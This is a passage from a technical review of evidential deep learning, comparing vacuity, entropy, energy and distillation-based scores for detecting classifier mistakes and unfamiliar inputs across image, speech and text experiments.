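Distillation trains one network, the student, to reproduce the behaviour of many, so that a prediction again needs only a single pass. Ordinary distillation trains the student on the ensemble's average probabilities, which discards the disagreement between models. *Credal Ensemble Distillation for Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) explains that *distribution* distillation keeps this disagreement by having the student output the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution. The student's loss is low when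 this distribution gives high density to the lists of probabilities that the individual models predicted. The more the models disagree about an image, the wider the best-fitting distribution is.

What the student's evidence means depends on why the models differ. Shen and colleagues compare three sources of disagreement:

- *Ensemble distillation* uses 100 networks trained on the same data from different random starting points.
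- *Dropout distillation* uses one network, run 100 times with random changes to its internal values.
- *Bootstrap distillation*, their own proposal, uses 100 networks trained on different random subsets, each containing 80% of the training data.

*Toward Efficient Uncertainty in LLMs through Evidential Knowledge Distillation* (2025) trains a student model on a language model's predictions under different prompts. The student learns how much the answer depends on the prompt's wording, which need not reflect how much relevant training data there was.

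Bootstrap distillation is the most closely tied to the training data, and it resembles the resampling standard that Jürgens and colleagues proposed. Shen and colleagues found that its epistemic uncertainty fell steadily towards zero as the training set grew, while that of the standard evidential methods did not.

The estimated uncertainty may still be wrong, because subsets of one dataset overlap heavily and so vary less than fresh datasets would. For the share of heads in 100 tosses of a fair coin, the correct standard deviation is 0.05. Random subsets of 80 of those tosses give a standard deviation of only about 0.025. Matching a Dirichlet distribution to this spread would give an S of about 400 instead of 100. Neural networks also vary for other reasons, such as their random starting points, so the size of the error will differ in practice.

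### What distillation gains and costs

Shen and colleagues tested the distilled networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Their unfamiliar inputs were house numbers, pictures of clothing, photographs from Tiny-ImageNet and artificially corrupted images. The first column below gives the average AUROC over these four sets, with mutual information as the score. The other columns show how well the top probability separated mistakes from correct predictions. Fisher-EDL is a later variant of the 2018 squared-error loss.

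| Method | Unfamiliar inputs, CIFAR-10 | Mistakes, CIFAR-10 | Mistakes, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 evidential method | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Belief Matching | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| Fisher-EDL | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| Dropout distillation | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| Ensemble distillation | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Bootstrap distillation | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.86 |

On CIFAR-10, distillation made little difference to either task. The gains were larger for unfamiliar inputs on CIFAR-100, where ensemble distillation averaged 0.76, compared with 0.71 for Belief Matching and 0.67 for the 2018 method. Dropout distillation averaged 0.59, so distillation doesn't always help.

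Fisher-EDL matched or slightly beat bootstrap distillation at separating mistakes from correct predictions on both datasets, so the AUROCs do not strongly support Shen and colleagues' conclusion that distillation has a clear advantage in selective classification too. The distilled network's advantage was that it made fewer mistakes, with 65% accuracy on CIFAR-100 against 56% for Fisher-EDL. The test used top probability and entropy as its scores, so it doesn't show whether total evidence became a better warning of error.

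Bootstrap distillation takes a lot of computation to train, but the trained student needs only one pass per image. The method requires 100 training runs before the student's own. If each run takes two hours, this first stage takes 200 hours of computation, although different machines can share the work. Using fewer models reduces the computation, but Shen and colleagues found that detection of unfamiliar inputs improved as they went from 5 models to 100, especially on CIFAR-100.

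Like the standard evidential losses, the student's loss is computed only on the training images. If those images are all digits, the 100 models might disagree about a photograph of a cat, but the student would have to extrapolate to reproduce that disagreement.

### Training on exact counts

If the problem is that datasets contain no correct value for the amount of evidence, one remedy is to supply one. *Decoupling Is Not Identification* (Wang, 2026) does this with text, where exact counting is easy. The experiment uses a small language model trained on chapters of *Moby-Dick* to predict each character from the previous eight. A program can count how often any eight-character string, which Wang calls a context, occurs in the training chapters. These chapters contain about a million characters and 511,526 different contexts.

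The model outputs its class probabilities and the Dirichlet strength S separately, so changing S cannot change the prediction. This differs from the usual evidential network, in which a probability near 1 requires a lot of evidence. With 48 possible characters, the target for a context that occurs n times is

S* = 4.8 + n

where 4.8 is the minimum value of S, and the count loss is (log S − log S*)². Wang adds this loss, with a weight of 0.3, to ordinary cross-entropy.

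To check whether the model learns something general, Wang withholds the count labels of 20% of the contexts, though the model still learns to predict the next character after them. The main analysis covers held-out contexts that occur at least twice and almost always precede the same character. It measures how well S ranks these contexts by count, after removing what entropy and the top probability already predict. The result is a partial correlation, which is 0 if S adds no information and 1 if the ranking is perfect.

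| Training | Partial correlation, held-out contexts | AUROC of vacuity for unseen contexts |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, no loss on S | 0.001 | 0.507 |
| Standard evidential loss | 0.001 | 0.508 |
| Standard evidential loss, α = e + 1 | −0.036 | 0.522 |
| Cross-entropy with count labels | 0.201 | 0.772 |

Without count labels, S carried essentially no information about how often a context had occurred. This directly supports the critics, since the standard evidential loss did no better than having no loss on S. With the labels, S had a modest but clear correlation with how often a context had occurred. Wang also matched pairs of held-out contexts that had the same predicted character and nearly the same probabilities. In each pair, one context had occurred at least 20 times and the other at most twice. The count-trained model gave the more frequent context a higher S in 82% of the pairs,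 compared with 53% for the model trained with the standard evidential loss.

The last column shows how well vacuity distinguishes contexts in the later chapters that never occurred in the training chapters. The count-trained model's AUROC was 0.772, while the predictive entropy of an ordinary model scored 0.490, no better than chance. An unseen string of characters can be as predictable as a familiar one, so entropy does not indicate that it is new. A search for the nearest of 50,000 stored contexts scored 0.769 but required storing at least 600,000 numbers, while the count-trained model needed 65 extra parameters. Looking up the exact string in the training text identifies unseen contexts perfectly by definition, so a system that can keep and search the text does not need an estimate.

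Even with supervision, S estimated the count itself poorly. On held-out contexts, it was typically off by a factor of about 1.8, compared with about 1.4 for predicting the same value for every context. The constant had the lower error because most contexts occur only a few times. S did better than the constant when Wang weighted rare and frequent contexts equally.

Count labels also worked poorly with the standard evidential loss. At the normal weight, adding them raised the correlation only to 0.022. In a single run with a much larger weight, the correlation reached 0.133, but accuracy fell to 34%, compared with 48% for the model trained with cross-entropy and counts.

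### Familiar contexts and wrong predictions

Wang then used the count-trained model for selective prediction. Accepting predictions in order of entropy gave an AURC of 0.283 (lower is better), and accepting them in order of vacuity gave 0.515. A random ordering would average 0.517, the model's overall error rate. Vacuity was therefore almost useless for finding this model's mistakes, although it could recognize unseen contexts. When Wang combined the two scores and chose the weights on separate chapters, the best weight for vacuity was zero.

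This happens because a familiar context can be hard to continue and an unfamiliar one can be easy. The eight characters " of the " occur very often in English, but almost any letter can follow them. Even if "y harpoo" never appeared in the training chapters, the next letter is almost certainly "n". Vacuity trained on counts should be low for " of the " and high for "y harpoo", which correctly reflects the amount of evidence but is the opposite of what a warning of error should show.

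Wang found that 56% of the model's errors were on contexts that had occurred in training. A threshold that rejected only unseen contexts would miss all of these errors. Contexts that had occurred at least 20 times accounted for 12% of all errors.

The experiment is small, covering one novel and a two-layer model with eight characters of context. The model gets half of its predictions wrong, and many of its cases are ambiguous. The same kind of vacuity could predict error much better in a task where most mistakes come from rare inputs. Exact repeats are rare among photographs, so applying the method to them would also require defining which images are similar enough to count as evidence for one another. Wang suggests choosing that target to suit the decision the score will inform, and gives the risk of error in selective prediction as one possible target.

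## Does vacuity pick out a classifier's mistakes?

In Wang's text experiment, vacuity trained on exact counts predicted errors much less well than predictive entropy did. Most evidential networks are trained without count labels, but some use the KL regularizer, which lowers the evidence on inputs the network can't classify. Vacuity in those networks could therefore be higher on mistakes even if it has little to do with the amount of training data.

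That alone wouldn't justify using vacuity for selective prediction on ordinary test inputs, because predictive entropy also tends to be higher on mistakes. Vacuity would have to rank mistakes above correct answers more reliably than entropy does, and the formulas limit how far the two rankings can differ.

### When vacuity and entropy give the same ranking

As noted earlier, vacuity limits how confident an evidential network can be:

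top probability ≤ 1 − (K − 1)u/K

The two sides are equal when all the evidence supports one class. If every output has this form, vacuity, entropy and the top probability rank the inputs identically, so all three have the same AUROC and AURC. With ten classes, for example, a vacuity of 0.2 gives a top probability of 0.82 and an entropy of 0.87, while a vacuity of 0.1 gives 0.91 and 0.50.

Vacuity and entropy can rank predictions differently only when the network spreads evidence over several classes. Suppose it outputs 40 units of evidence for "frog" on one photograph and none for the other nine classes. On another photograph it outputs 45 units for "cat", 45 for "dog" and none for the other eight. The frog photograph has the higher vacuity, 0.20 against 0.10, but the cat-or-dog photograph has the higher entropy, 1.08 against 0.87. If the system can reject only one, it rejects the frog photograph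 when it uses vacuity and the cat-or-dog photograph when it uses entropy. Under the network's probabilities, the frog prediction has an 18% chance of being wrong and the other has a 54% chance. Vacuity is the better criterion only if those probabilities are so misleading that predictions with little evidence are wrong more often than predictions with evenly divided evidence.

Vacuity also limits how low entropy can be. For a given S, entropy is lowest when all the evidence supports one class, so every ten-class input with a vacuity above 0.2 has an entropy above 0.87. Rejecting all inputs with an entropy above 0.87 therefore rejects everything that a vacuity threshold of 0.2 would, along with inputs like the cat-or-dog photograph. At matched thresholds like these, vacuity never flags a mistake that entropy misses, so its only possible advantage is rejecting fewer correct answers. A separate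 measure of evidence would be most useful for predictions that are nearly certain but poorly supported, and a network of this kind can't output them.

The KL regularizer removes most of the spread of evidence across classes that would let the rankings differ. *Revisiting Essential and Nonessential Settings of Evidential Deep Learning* (2024), a follow-up to R-EDL, gives the average evidence on CIFAR-10 test images. With the regularizer, the 2018 method produced 283 units for the true class and 1.7 for the other nine classes combined. Without it, the figures were 1,123 and 49.

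The follow-up also compares vacuity with the top probability on six sets of unfamiliar photographs. With R-EDL, which keeps the regularizer, the results for the two scores never differed by more than 0.01 on a 100-point scale. When the researchers dropped the regularizer, the results differed by up to 2.1 points. They consider the regularizer a mistake in most settings, because a badly written 3 that resembles an 8 should produce some evidence for 8.

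So how closely the scores agree depends on the regularizer's weight, which varies a lot in practice. The *probly* library's experiments use a final weight of 1.0 on CIFAR-10 but only 0.01 on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs.

### Nine ways to train a speech recognizer

Hayta and colleagues compared the two scores most directly. They trained classifiers with the same network architecture to recognize 30 spoken commands from the Google Speech Commands dataset. They used nine combinations of output function and loss, and trained each five times.

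For each network, they sorted the test recordings by entropy or by vacuity, then accepted as many as possible while keeping the accuracy of the accepted answers at a target level. The table gives the percentage of *all* recordings that the system accepted and classified correctly, averaged over the five runs. Higher is better, because a good uncertainty measure can reach the target without rejecting many correct answers.

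| Output and loss | KL regularizer | No rejection | Entropy, 99% target | Vacuity, 99% target | Entropy, 99.9% target | Vacuity, 99.9% target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, ordinary cross-entropy | No | 97.2 | 96.5 | 95.5 | 88.4 | 62.0 |
| Softmax, expected cross-entropy | No | 97.0 | 96.1 | 94.5 | 87.8 | 50.8 |
| Softplus without the added 1, ordinary cross-entropy | No | 97.1 | 96.1 | 63.9 | 87.6 | 52.9 |
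| Evidential, expected cross-entropy | No | 96.7 | 94.8 | 89.3 | 75.6 | 47.1 |
| Softmax, ordinary cross-entropy | Yes | 96.8 | 95.8 | 95.7 | 84.5 | 80.4 |
| Evidential, expected cross-entropy | Yes | 96.9 | 95.8 | 95.7 | 81.6 | 81.6 |
| Evidential, expected squared error | Yes | 96.6 | 94.9 | 94.9 | 80.9 | 80.9 |
| Evidential, plug-in cross-entropy | Unclear | 96.8 | 95.7 | 95.7 | 83.6 | 83.6 |
| Evidential, plug-in squared error | Unclear | 96.6 | 94.9 | 94.9 | 82.5 | 82.5 |

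At the 99.9% target, the system may misclassify at most one in a thousand of the commands it accepts. The ordinary softmax classifier with entropy met this target while answering 88.4% of all recordings correctly. The regularized evidential network answered about 81.6% correctly with either score. Without the regularizer, the evidential network answered only 47.1% correctly with vacuity. It had to reject more than half the recordings to meet the target, although it misclassified only 3.3% of all recordings.

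The columns match because almost all the evidence in the regularized evidential networks supports one class. The algebra shows that, in this case, entropy and vacuity accept nearly the same recordings. The regularizer concentrated the evidence this way even though, by the end of training, it had reached only half its full weight with expected cross-entropy and a third with squared error.

The equivalence does not hold for the regularized softmax network, whose scores differ at the strict target, 84.5 against 80.4. They differ because its probabilities leave out the 1 that an evidential network adds to each class's evidence, so its total evidence can vary independently of its probabilities.

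The training settings list no KL regularizer for the two plug-in variants, yet their results for the two scores match as closely as those of the regularized networks. Both variants may still have been trained with it, since the unregularized evidential network gave very different results for the two scores.

Adding the regularizer to the softmax classifier raised its result with vacuity from 62.0 to 80.4 but lowered its result with entropy from 88.4 to 84.5. The regularizer made vacuity much more useful, mainly by making it behave like entropy. Entropy from a plain softmax network was still the best option at the 99.9% target, and no variant did noticeably better with vacuity than with entropy at any target.

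Vacuity was still useful without the regularizer. At the 99% target, the plain softmax network did nearly as well with vacuity as with entropy. Vacuity fell further behind at stricter targets, where a few confidently wrong answers can force the system to reject a large share of the correct ones. Such answers probably also explain the variation between runs. Two standard deviations were about 16 points for the 47.1 figure and 17 for the 62.0, but only 2.4 for the 88.4. The runs vary too much to rank the unregularized networks by how well their vacuity works.

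There are two other reasons to be cautious about the exact figures. First, Hayta and colleagues used weight decay, a general penalty on large weights, only in the networks without the KL regularizer, so the regularizer isn't the only difference between the two groups. Comparing scores from the *same* trained network avoids this problem and bears most directly on vacuity's value. Second, the researchers chose each threshold using the correct answers for the test recordings. An engineer would have to set it on other data, and the accuracy on new recordings could miss the target.

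The experiment covers one dataset, with test recordings from the same source as the training data. Hayta and colleagues suggest studying when the two rankings disagree and combining them with a separate threshold for each. In their regularized evidential networks, the rankings hardly disagree, so combining them this way would help little.

### Rejecting photographs by vacuity

Experiments with photographs show more clearly that vacuity can find mistakes, although they rarely compare it with entropy. Pandey and colleagues measured accuracy on CIFAR-100 predictions whose vacuity fell below various thresholds. Without the KL regularizer, nearly all predictions had low vacuity, including the wrong ones, so a moderate threshold accepted almost everything. Increasing the regularizer's weight spread vacuity over a wider range, and lowering the threshold then raised accuracy. But too much weight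 reduced the network's overall accuracy.

They found a more extreme case in a network that restores damaged photographs of faces by choosing among 1,024 stored image codes. Without the regularizer, its vacuity never exceeded about 0.005, although many of its choices were wrong. With each code treated as a class, a vacuity of 0.005 corresponds to more than 200,000 units of evidence. With a regularizer weight of only 0.01, low-vacuity choices became more accurate than the rest.

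A narrow range of scores doesn't by itself prevent vacuity from flagging mistakes. AUROC and AURC depend only on the order of the scores, and an engineer could set a threshold of 0.001 instead of 0.5. But unregularized vacuity did badly in the speech experiment, which also used only the order, so its ranking was a problem as well as its scale.

Pandey and colleagues also measured each network's accuracy on the CIFAR-100 images it was most confident about, with confidence defined through vacuity. The table shows three of their networks. The "extra term" is the loss term described earlier that restores learning at zero evidence.

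| Share of images kept | ReLU | Exponential | Exponential with extra term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99.2% | 99.4% | 99.6% |
| 20% | 98.5% | 99.2% | 99.4% |
| 50% | 90.6% | 96.5% | 96.4% |
| 80% | 70.3% | 86.2% | 86.3% |
| 100% | 55.5% | 75.8% | 76.0% |

Vacuity ranked the mistakes very well here. The exponential network misclassified about 24% of the images. After it rejected the half it was less confident about, the remaining mistakes were 1.7% of all images, so the rejected half contained about 93% of the mistakes. The extra term made almost no difference to the ranking.

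However, the comparison covers only evidential networks, and it leaves out both their entropy and a softmax classifier's top probability, which *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (2026) calls the "canonical failure-prediction baseline". The figures therefore show that vacuity works on these images, but not that it works better than the alternatives.

Pandey and colleagues warn against judging such networks by expected calibration error, which was deceptively low for their network with 34% accuracy. Low calibration error also doesn't show that a classifier's confidence can pick out its mistakes. A classifier that is right 34% of the time and assigns 34% confidence to every image has no calibration error, but its confidence can't separate mistakes from correct answers, so its AUROC for detecting mistakes is 0.5.

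### Other favourable results

The CIFAR-10 tests in *Revisiting Essential and Nonessential Settings of Evidential Deep Learning* also support using vacuity to pick out mistakes. The paper measures how well each method separates correct predictions from mistakes, using the area under the precision–recall curve. A random ranking of the predictions would score about the network's accuracy, here 88 to 90, and a perfect ranking would score 100. With predictions ranked by vacuity, the 2018 method scored 98.7 and R-EDL scored 99.0.

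The average evidence figures help explain this. About 11.5% of the 2018 network's predictions were wrong. Even if all its evidence for wrong classes had come from those images, that evidence would have averaged only about 15 units per image. The evidence for the true class must have been lower, because the network chose a wrong class. Misclassified images therefore averaged at most about 30 units in total, while correctly classified ones averaged more than 300. The KL regularizer had the effect Sensoy and colleagues intended on test images as well as on training images.

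Yet vacuity had no clear advantage over ordinary confidence in this test. Monte Carlo dropout, with its top probability as the confidence measure, scored 98.9 to R-EDL's 99.0 at almost the same accuracy. An ensemble of five networks scored 99.3, although its higher accuracy would raise the score even without a better ranking. Removing the KL regularizer from R-EDL lowered its score to 98.8 but improved its detection of unfamiliar images. This fits the idea that the regularizer makes vacuity better at flagging mistakes and worse at detecting unfamiliar images, but the drop in score is small.

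*Uncertainty-Aware Wildfire Smoke Density Classification from Satellite Imagery* (Chodavarapu, 2026) tests vacuity on a more practical problem, classifying smoke in satellite images as light, moderate or heavy. The network was trained with the KL regularizer at a weight of 0.1. On 6,299 test images, vacuity had a rank correlation of 0.262 with error. Because mistakes were rare, even a perfect ranking would have reached only about 0.49. A correlation of 0.262 corresponds to an AUROC of roughly 0.77. Dissonance did slightly better, with a correlation of 0.277.

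Rejecting images by vacuity improved accuracy, up to a point:

| Share of images kept | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 100% | 91.1% |
| 80% | 95.3% |
| 50% | 96.7% |
| 30% | 96.5% |
| 20% | 95.1% |

Rejecting the most uncertain fifth of the images removed more than half the mistakes. When fewer than 50% of the images were accepted, accuracy stopped rising and then fell, so some of the network's mistakes were among its lowest-vacuity predictions. Chodavarapu attributes the fall to heavy-smoke images dominating the accepted set. This is hard to reconcile with the average vacuities, which were 0.095 for heavy smoke and 0.043 for light smoke, because light-smoke images should then have been rejected last.

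Vacuity behaved as its proponents hope on the moderate-smoke class. Moderate smoke made up less than 7% of the labelled images, and the network recognized only 9% of the moderate test images. Its average vacuity on them was 0.187, the highest of the three classes. A score that rises when evidence is scarce can flag mistakes that cluster in a rare class. But moderate smoke also lies between the other two classes, so the regularizer could have raised vacuity because the images were ambiguous. The experiment can't distinguish the effect of scarce evidence from that of ambiguity.

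Entropy and the top probability can both be calculated from an ordinary classifier's output and used as uncertainty estimates, but Chodavarapu argues that ordinary classifiers can't support selective prediction because they provide no such estimate. The omission matters because a softmax network with the same image-processing backbone was 94.4% accurate on *all* the images, and the evidential system had to reject nearly a fifth of them to do better. Much of the evidential system's lower accuracy came from combining the evidential output with an added attention module, since the evidential version without the module reached 93.9%. The labels are another weakness, because Chodavarapu calculated them from the images' colours, which the network also receives as input. A "mistake" is therefore a departure from that calculation and not necessarily a wrong judgement about smoke.

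### Vacuity and human disagreement

People also disagree about how to label some images and sentences. Sulc (2026), in *Neural Networks with Differentiable Belief-Function Layers*, tested whether vacuity rises with this disagreement, using a network that calculates vacuity differently.

Three output layers, or heads, receive the same features from a shared network. Each head produces evidence and converts it to belief masses and a vacuity by the usual formulas. The network then merges the heads with a rule that Ronald Yager proposed in 1987. For two heads, the merged vacuity is

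u = u₁u₂ + conflict

where the conflict is the total of the products of belief masses that the heads assign to different classes. A third head joins in the same way.

Suppose two heads each have a vacuity of 0.1. If both assign the remaining 0.9 to "cat", there is no conflict and the merged vacuity is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. If one assigns 0.9 to "cat" and the other assigns 0.9 to "dog", the conflict is 0.81, and Yager's rule adds it to the 0.01 to give a merged vacuity of 0.82. Each head has plenty of evidence in both cases, so under the standard definition the second case would have high dissonance and low vacuity, but Yager's rule treats the disagreement as ignorance.

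Dempster's rule, the traditional alternative, discards the conflict and rescales the remaining masses to sum to 1. This gives the disagreeing heads a merged vacuity of only 0.05. Sulc prefers Yager's rule partly because the rescaling can make gradients extremely large when heads disagree.

The image test used CIFAR-10H, in which about 50 people labelled each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. The network trained only on ordinary labels. Its vacuity had a rank correlation of 0.278 with the entropy of the human labels. It also distinguished the most disputed tenth of the images from the least disputed tenth with an AUROC of 0.77. Average vacuity increased steadily across five levels of disagreement, but only from 0.008 to 0.043, so a threshold near 0.5 would have missed most of the disputed images.

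Dempster's rule ranked the images almost as well, with a correlation of 0.263, although its vacuity on the most disputed tenth of them was about nine times smaller. Counting conflict as ignorance therefore changed the size of the vacuity values much more than the ranking of the images.

For text, Sulc used 1,514 sentence pairs from ChaosNLI, in which 100 people judged how the two sentences in each pair relate. Vacuity correlated with human disagreement at 0.346, and the entropy of a softmax output at 0.390. A score calculated from the size of a classifier's raw outputs also correlated at 0.346. Sulc values vacuity because it can be interpreted as an amount of ignorance, and doesn't claim that it ranks disagreement better than these scores. Sulc reports no comparison with entropy for the images, and the correlations for both datasets come from a single training run.

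Disagreement among people is different from error by the network. The network can classify a photograph as a deer when everyone agrees it shows a frog, and it can match the recorded label on an image that divides people evenly. An image that divides people is likely to be ambiguous, so a correlation with disagreement is evidence that a score detects ambiguity. Vacuity in its original sense wasn't meant to detect ambiguity. It does so here because its formula adds the conflict between heads, so the result can't be applied to vacuity calculated as K/S.

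### What researchers use to find mistakes

Several evidential papers use total evidence only to detect unfamiliar inputs and use another score to detect mistakes. *Uncertainty Estimation by Flexible Evidential Deep Learning* (2025) ranks possible misclassifications by aleatoric uncertainty and possible OOD inputs by epistemic uncertainty. In *Robustness Meets Uncertainty*, Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt (2026) call Dirichlet strength a principled stand-in for epistemic uncertainty, but their selective classifier rejects inputs by predictive entropy. They argue that evidential scores often rank inputs well in practice, even if the values don't faithfully represent the network's knowledge. Shen and colleagues also used the top probability and entropy in their selective-classification comparison.

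This choice makes sense where evidence totals carry their own information. *CUPID* (Xu and Fan, 2026) tested several methods on two medical-image datasets, GLV2 and HAM10000. One was a Posterior Network, which calculates evidence from density and so doesn't rely on the KL regularizer to shape it. Its aleatoric score separated mistakes from correct predictions better than its epistemic score on both datasets, with AUROCs of 0.671 against 0.559 on GLV2 and 0.793 against 0.751 on HAM10000. Monte Carlo dropout did better than either score, with 0.768 on GLV2 and 0.829 on HAM10000.

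The citation-network experiments in *Uncertainty Aware Semi-Supervised Learning on Graph Data* also fit this pattern. Aleatoric uncertainty detected mistakes about as well as entropy, while epistemic uncertainty did about as poorly as vacuity. In drone detection, *Evidential Deep Learning for Multi-Modal Anti-UAV Detection* (2026) reports that vacuity adds nothing to entropy for ranking classification errors.

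## Does vacuity pick out unfamiliar inputs?

Vacuity rarely finds mistakes better than entropy does, but it should be better suited to detecting unfamiliar inputs, because it is supposed to rise when evidence is missing. The results described so far don't settle whether it is, because Sensoy and colleagues used entropy to score their 2018 tests on letters and withheld CIFAR-10 classes, and DIP-EDL, distillation and Wang's count labels all add something to the standard loss. It is less clear how well an evidential network detects unfamiliar inputs without these additions.

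Shen and colleagues' theorem is the main objection to vacuity as a measure of knowledge, yet they accept that evidential networks are efficient and useful detectors of OOD inputs. The two views are compatible because a detector only has to score unfamiliar inputs higher than familiar ones. The constant-vacuity formula could even help. If every familiar image has a vacuity near 0.09, an image with a vacuity of 0.4 stands out, whether or not vacuity measures knowledge.

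### Total evidence as energy

Shen and colleagues explain the success of evidential networks by comparing them with an existing detector. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (2020) computes a score called energy from the raw outputs of an ordinary classifier:

E = −log Σ_k exp(z_k)

Large raw outputs give low energy, which marks an input as familiar. The top softmax probability loses this information because its logarithm equals the energy E plus the largest raw output, so a rise shared by all the raw outputs cancels out. In the paper's example, a classifier trained on CIFAR-10 assigned a top probability of 1.0 to a CIFAR-10 photograph and 0.99 to a house number, but their energies, −11.19 and −7.11, were much easier to tell apart.

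Vacuity uses the same information. If a network computes evidence with the exponential function, its total evidence is exp(−E), so

u = K / (K + exp(−E))

Vacuity then rises whenever energy rises, so the two scores rank inputs identically and have the same AUROC. In the example, the total evidence would be about 72,400 units for the photograph and 1,220 for the house number, giving vacuities of 0.0001 and 0.008. The house number correctly gets the higher vacuity, although both values would normally suggest that the network had plenty of evidence. With ReLU or softplus, the match is only approximate. *Out-of-distribution Detection with Energy-based Models* (2023), a master's thesis, similarly concluded that Prior Networks and energy-based models use the same quantity to detect OOD inputs.

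Shen and colleagues extend the comparison to training. An energy-based detector can be fine-tuned with a loss that penalizes familiar images with energy above one limit and unfamiliar images with energy below another. In evidential terms, the first limit corresponds to a total of ν, the fixed amount of evidence that the loss favours for familiar images. The second corresponds to a total of K, which means no evidence. For ten classes and ν = 10,000, the limits are −9.21 and −2.30.

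The 2018 method and Prior Networks both reward evidence on familiar images. Unlike the 2018 method, Prior Networks also train on unfamiliar images, where they learn to lower evidence.

Training on unfamiliar images also changes what the score means. *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) proves that the best possible energy under the fine-tuning loss depends only on the probability that an input came from the familiar training set rather than the unfamiliar one. This energy varies linearly with that probability between the two limits. With the limits above, an input equally likely to come from either set has an energy of −5.76, or a total of about 316. Its K/S is 0.03, which is low enough to suggest that the input is clearly familiar. The optimal score therefore reflects how likely an input is to come from one particular dataset rather than another, and a different choice of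 unfamiliar images would change it.

Shen and colleagues also tested whether the Dirichlet-based loss matters by replacing it with the squared error between the logarithms of the network's Dirichlet parameters and those of fixed targets. With λ = 0.0001, the target parameter is 10,001 for the labelled class and 1 for every other class. Networks trained this way detected unfamiliar images about as well as the originals. On points in a plane, Belief Matching, which has neither a density model nor unfamiliar training examples, could not separate familiar from unfamiliar regions with either loss. These results support the view that evidential networks work as detectors because they learn large totals on familiar data, and that the theory of evidence behind the loss contributes little.

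An engineer who only needs a detector should therefore compare vacuity with the energy of an ordinary classifier, which takes one pass and no evidential training. Energy also has a weakness. *TriScore* (2026) points out that some classes get larger raw outputs than others on familiar data even when the evidence for an input is no stronger, so it subtracts each class's average output before computing the energy. An evidential network could have the same problem, since a class whose outputs are usually large would lower the vacuity of any input that resembled it.

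### Why a weaker regularizer helps

If evidential networks are detectors, engineers should choose λ, the weight of the KL regularizer, by how well the resulting network separates familiar from unfamiliar inputs. Shen and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 with λ set to 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and 0.0001, then averaged the AUROC over four sets of unfamiliar images. Detection improved as λ shrank.

For the losses that the constant-vacuity formula covers, this change raises the ideal total evidence on a familiar image from 10 units to 10,000 and lowers its vacuity from 0.5 to 0.001. The likely benefit is more room between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. The ideal Dirichlet strength for a familiar image is 20 at a weight of 0.1, which is twice the value for no evidence, and about a thousand times that value at a weight of 0.0001. The extra room doesn't raise the AUROC by itself, but it helps if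 the spread of the totals on familiar images doesn't grow by as much.

Because the regularizer makes vacuity better for detecting mistakes, an engineer who wants one threshold for both mistakes and unfamiliar inputs may have to accept worse detection of one of them.

### Flexible evidential deep learning

Some of the best recent results for evidential detectors come from flexible evidential deep learning, which Taeseong Yoon and Heeyoung Kim introduced in *Uncertainty Estimation by Flexible Evidential Deep Learning* in October 2025. They argue that a single Dirichlet distribution is too restrictive for ambiguous inputs, so their network predicts a mixture of K Dirichlet distributions, one for each class. The network outputs the Dirichlet parameters α_k, a weight p_k for each class (the weights sum to 1), and an extra amount τ. The kth distribution adds τ to the parameter of class k and has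 weight p_k.

Suppose an image can only be a 7 or a 9. An ordinary Dirichlet distribution with parameters (5, 5) has a single peak at equal probabilities. The flexible version with α = (1, 1), τ = 8 and equal weights is an even mixture of Dirichlet distributions with parameters (9, 1) and (1, 9). This represents the belief that the image is almost certainly a 7 or almost certainly a 9. Both versions predict a probability of 0.5 for each digit, and the parameters total 10 in both.

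Yoon and Kim measure epistemic uncertainty by adding up the variances of the class probabilities. In the example, this score is 0.05 for the ordinary distribution and 0.34 for the mixture, while vacuity, the number of classes divided by the total, would be 0.2 for both. Their score therefore isn't vacuity, because it rises when the mixture contains competing answers as well as when evidence is scarce.

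Training combines the expected squared error with a second squared error between the label and the weights p_k. It uses no KL regularizer. Spectral normalization limits how sharply the network's output can change between similar inputs.

The table gives the AUROC for detecting unfamiliar images. The 2018 method's epistemic score is K/S, and each of the other methods uses its own measure. DAEDL is an evidential method that also uses the estimated density of the training data. In the imbalanced versions of CIFAR-10, the rarest class has a tenth (mild) or a hundredth (heavy) as many images as the most common one. The noisy dataset, Dirty-MNIST, mixes ordinary handwritten digits with artificial ambiguous ones.

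| Training images | Unfamiliar images | 2018 method | R-EDL | DAEDL | Flexible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| CIFAR-100 | House numbers | 0.64 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| CIFAR-10, mild imbalance | House numbers | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
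| CIFAR-10, mild imbalance | CIFAR-100 | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.82 |
| CIFAR-10, heavy imbalance | House numbers | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| CIFAR-10, heavy imbalance | CIFAR-100 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| Dirty-MNIST | Clothing | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.96 | 0.98 |

The flexible method matches or beats the others in every row. Heavy class imbalance hurts every method, as one would expect, because the model has little evidence about photographs from classes with few training examples or from unknown classes. Even a perfect measure of evidence would therefore confuse some of them.

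The last row counts most against vacuity. The top probability of an ordinary softmax classifier separated clothing from digits with an AUROC of 0.89, compared with 0.62 for the 2018 method. Yoon and Kim also found that the 2018 network's vacuities for ambiguous digits and for clothing overlapped heavily, and that even some clean digits had high vacuity. Vacuity therefore did poorly at telling ambiguous inputs from unfamiliar ones, which is supposed to be its advantage over ordinary confidence scores. The overlap fits the earlier calculation, in which the KL regularizer lowers evidence on ambiguous images.

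Yoon and Kim's main results use the area under the precision–recall curve (AUPR), which makes this failure hard to see. The 2018 method's AUPR on Dirty-MNIST was 0.92, but a random score would get about 0.875. This baseline is high because Yoon and Kim treated familiar images as the positive cases, and the test sets contain 70,000 digits and 10,000 pictures of clothing.

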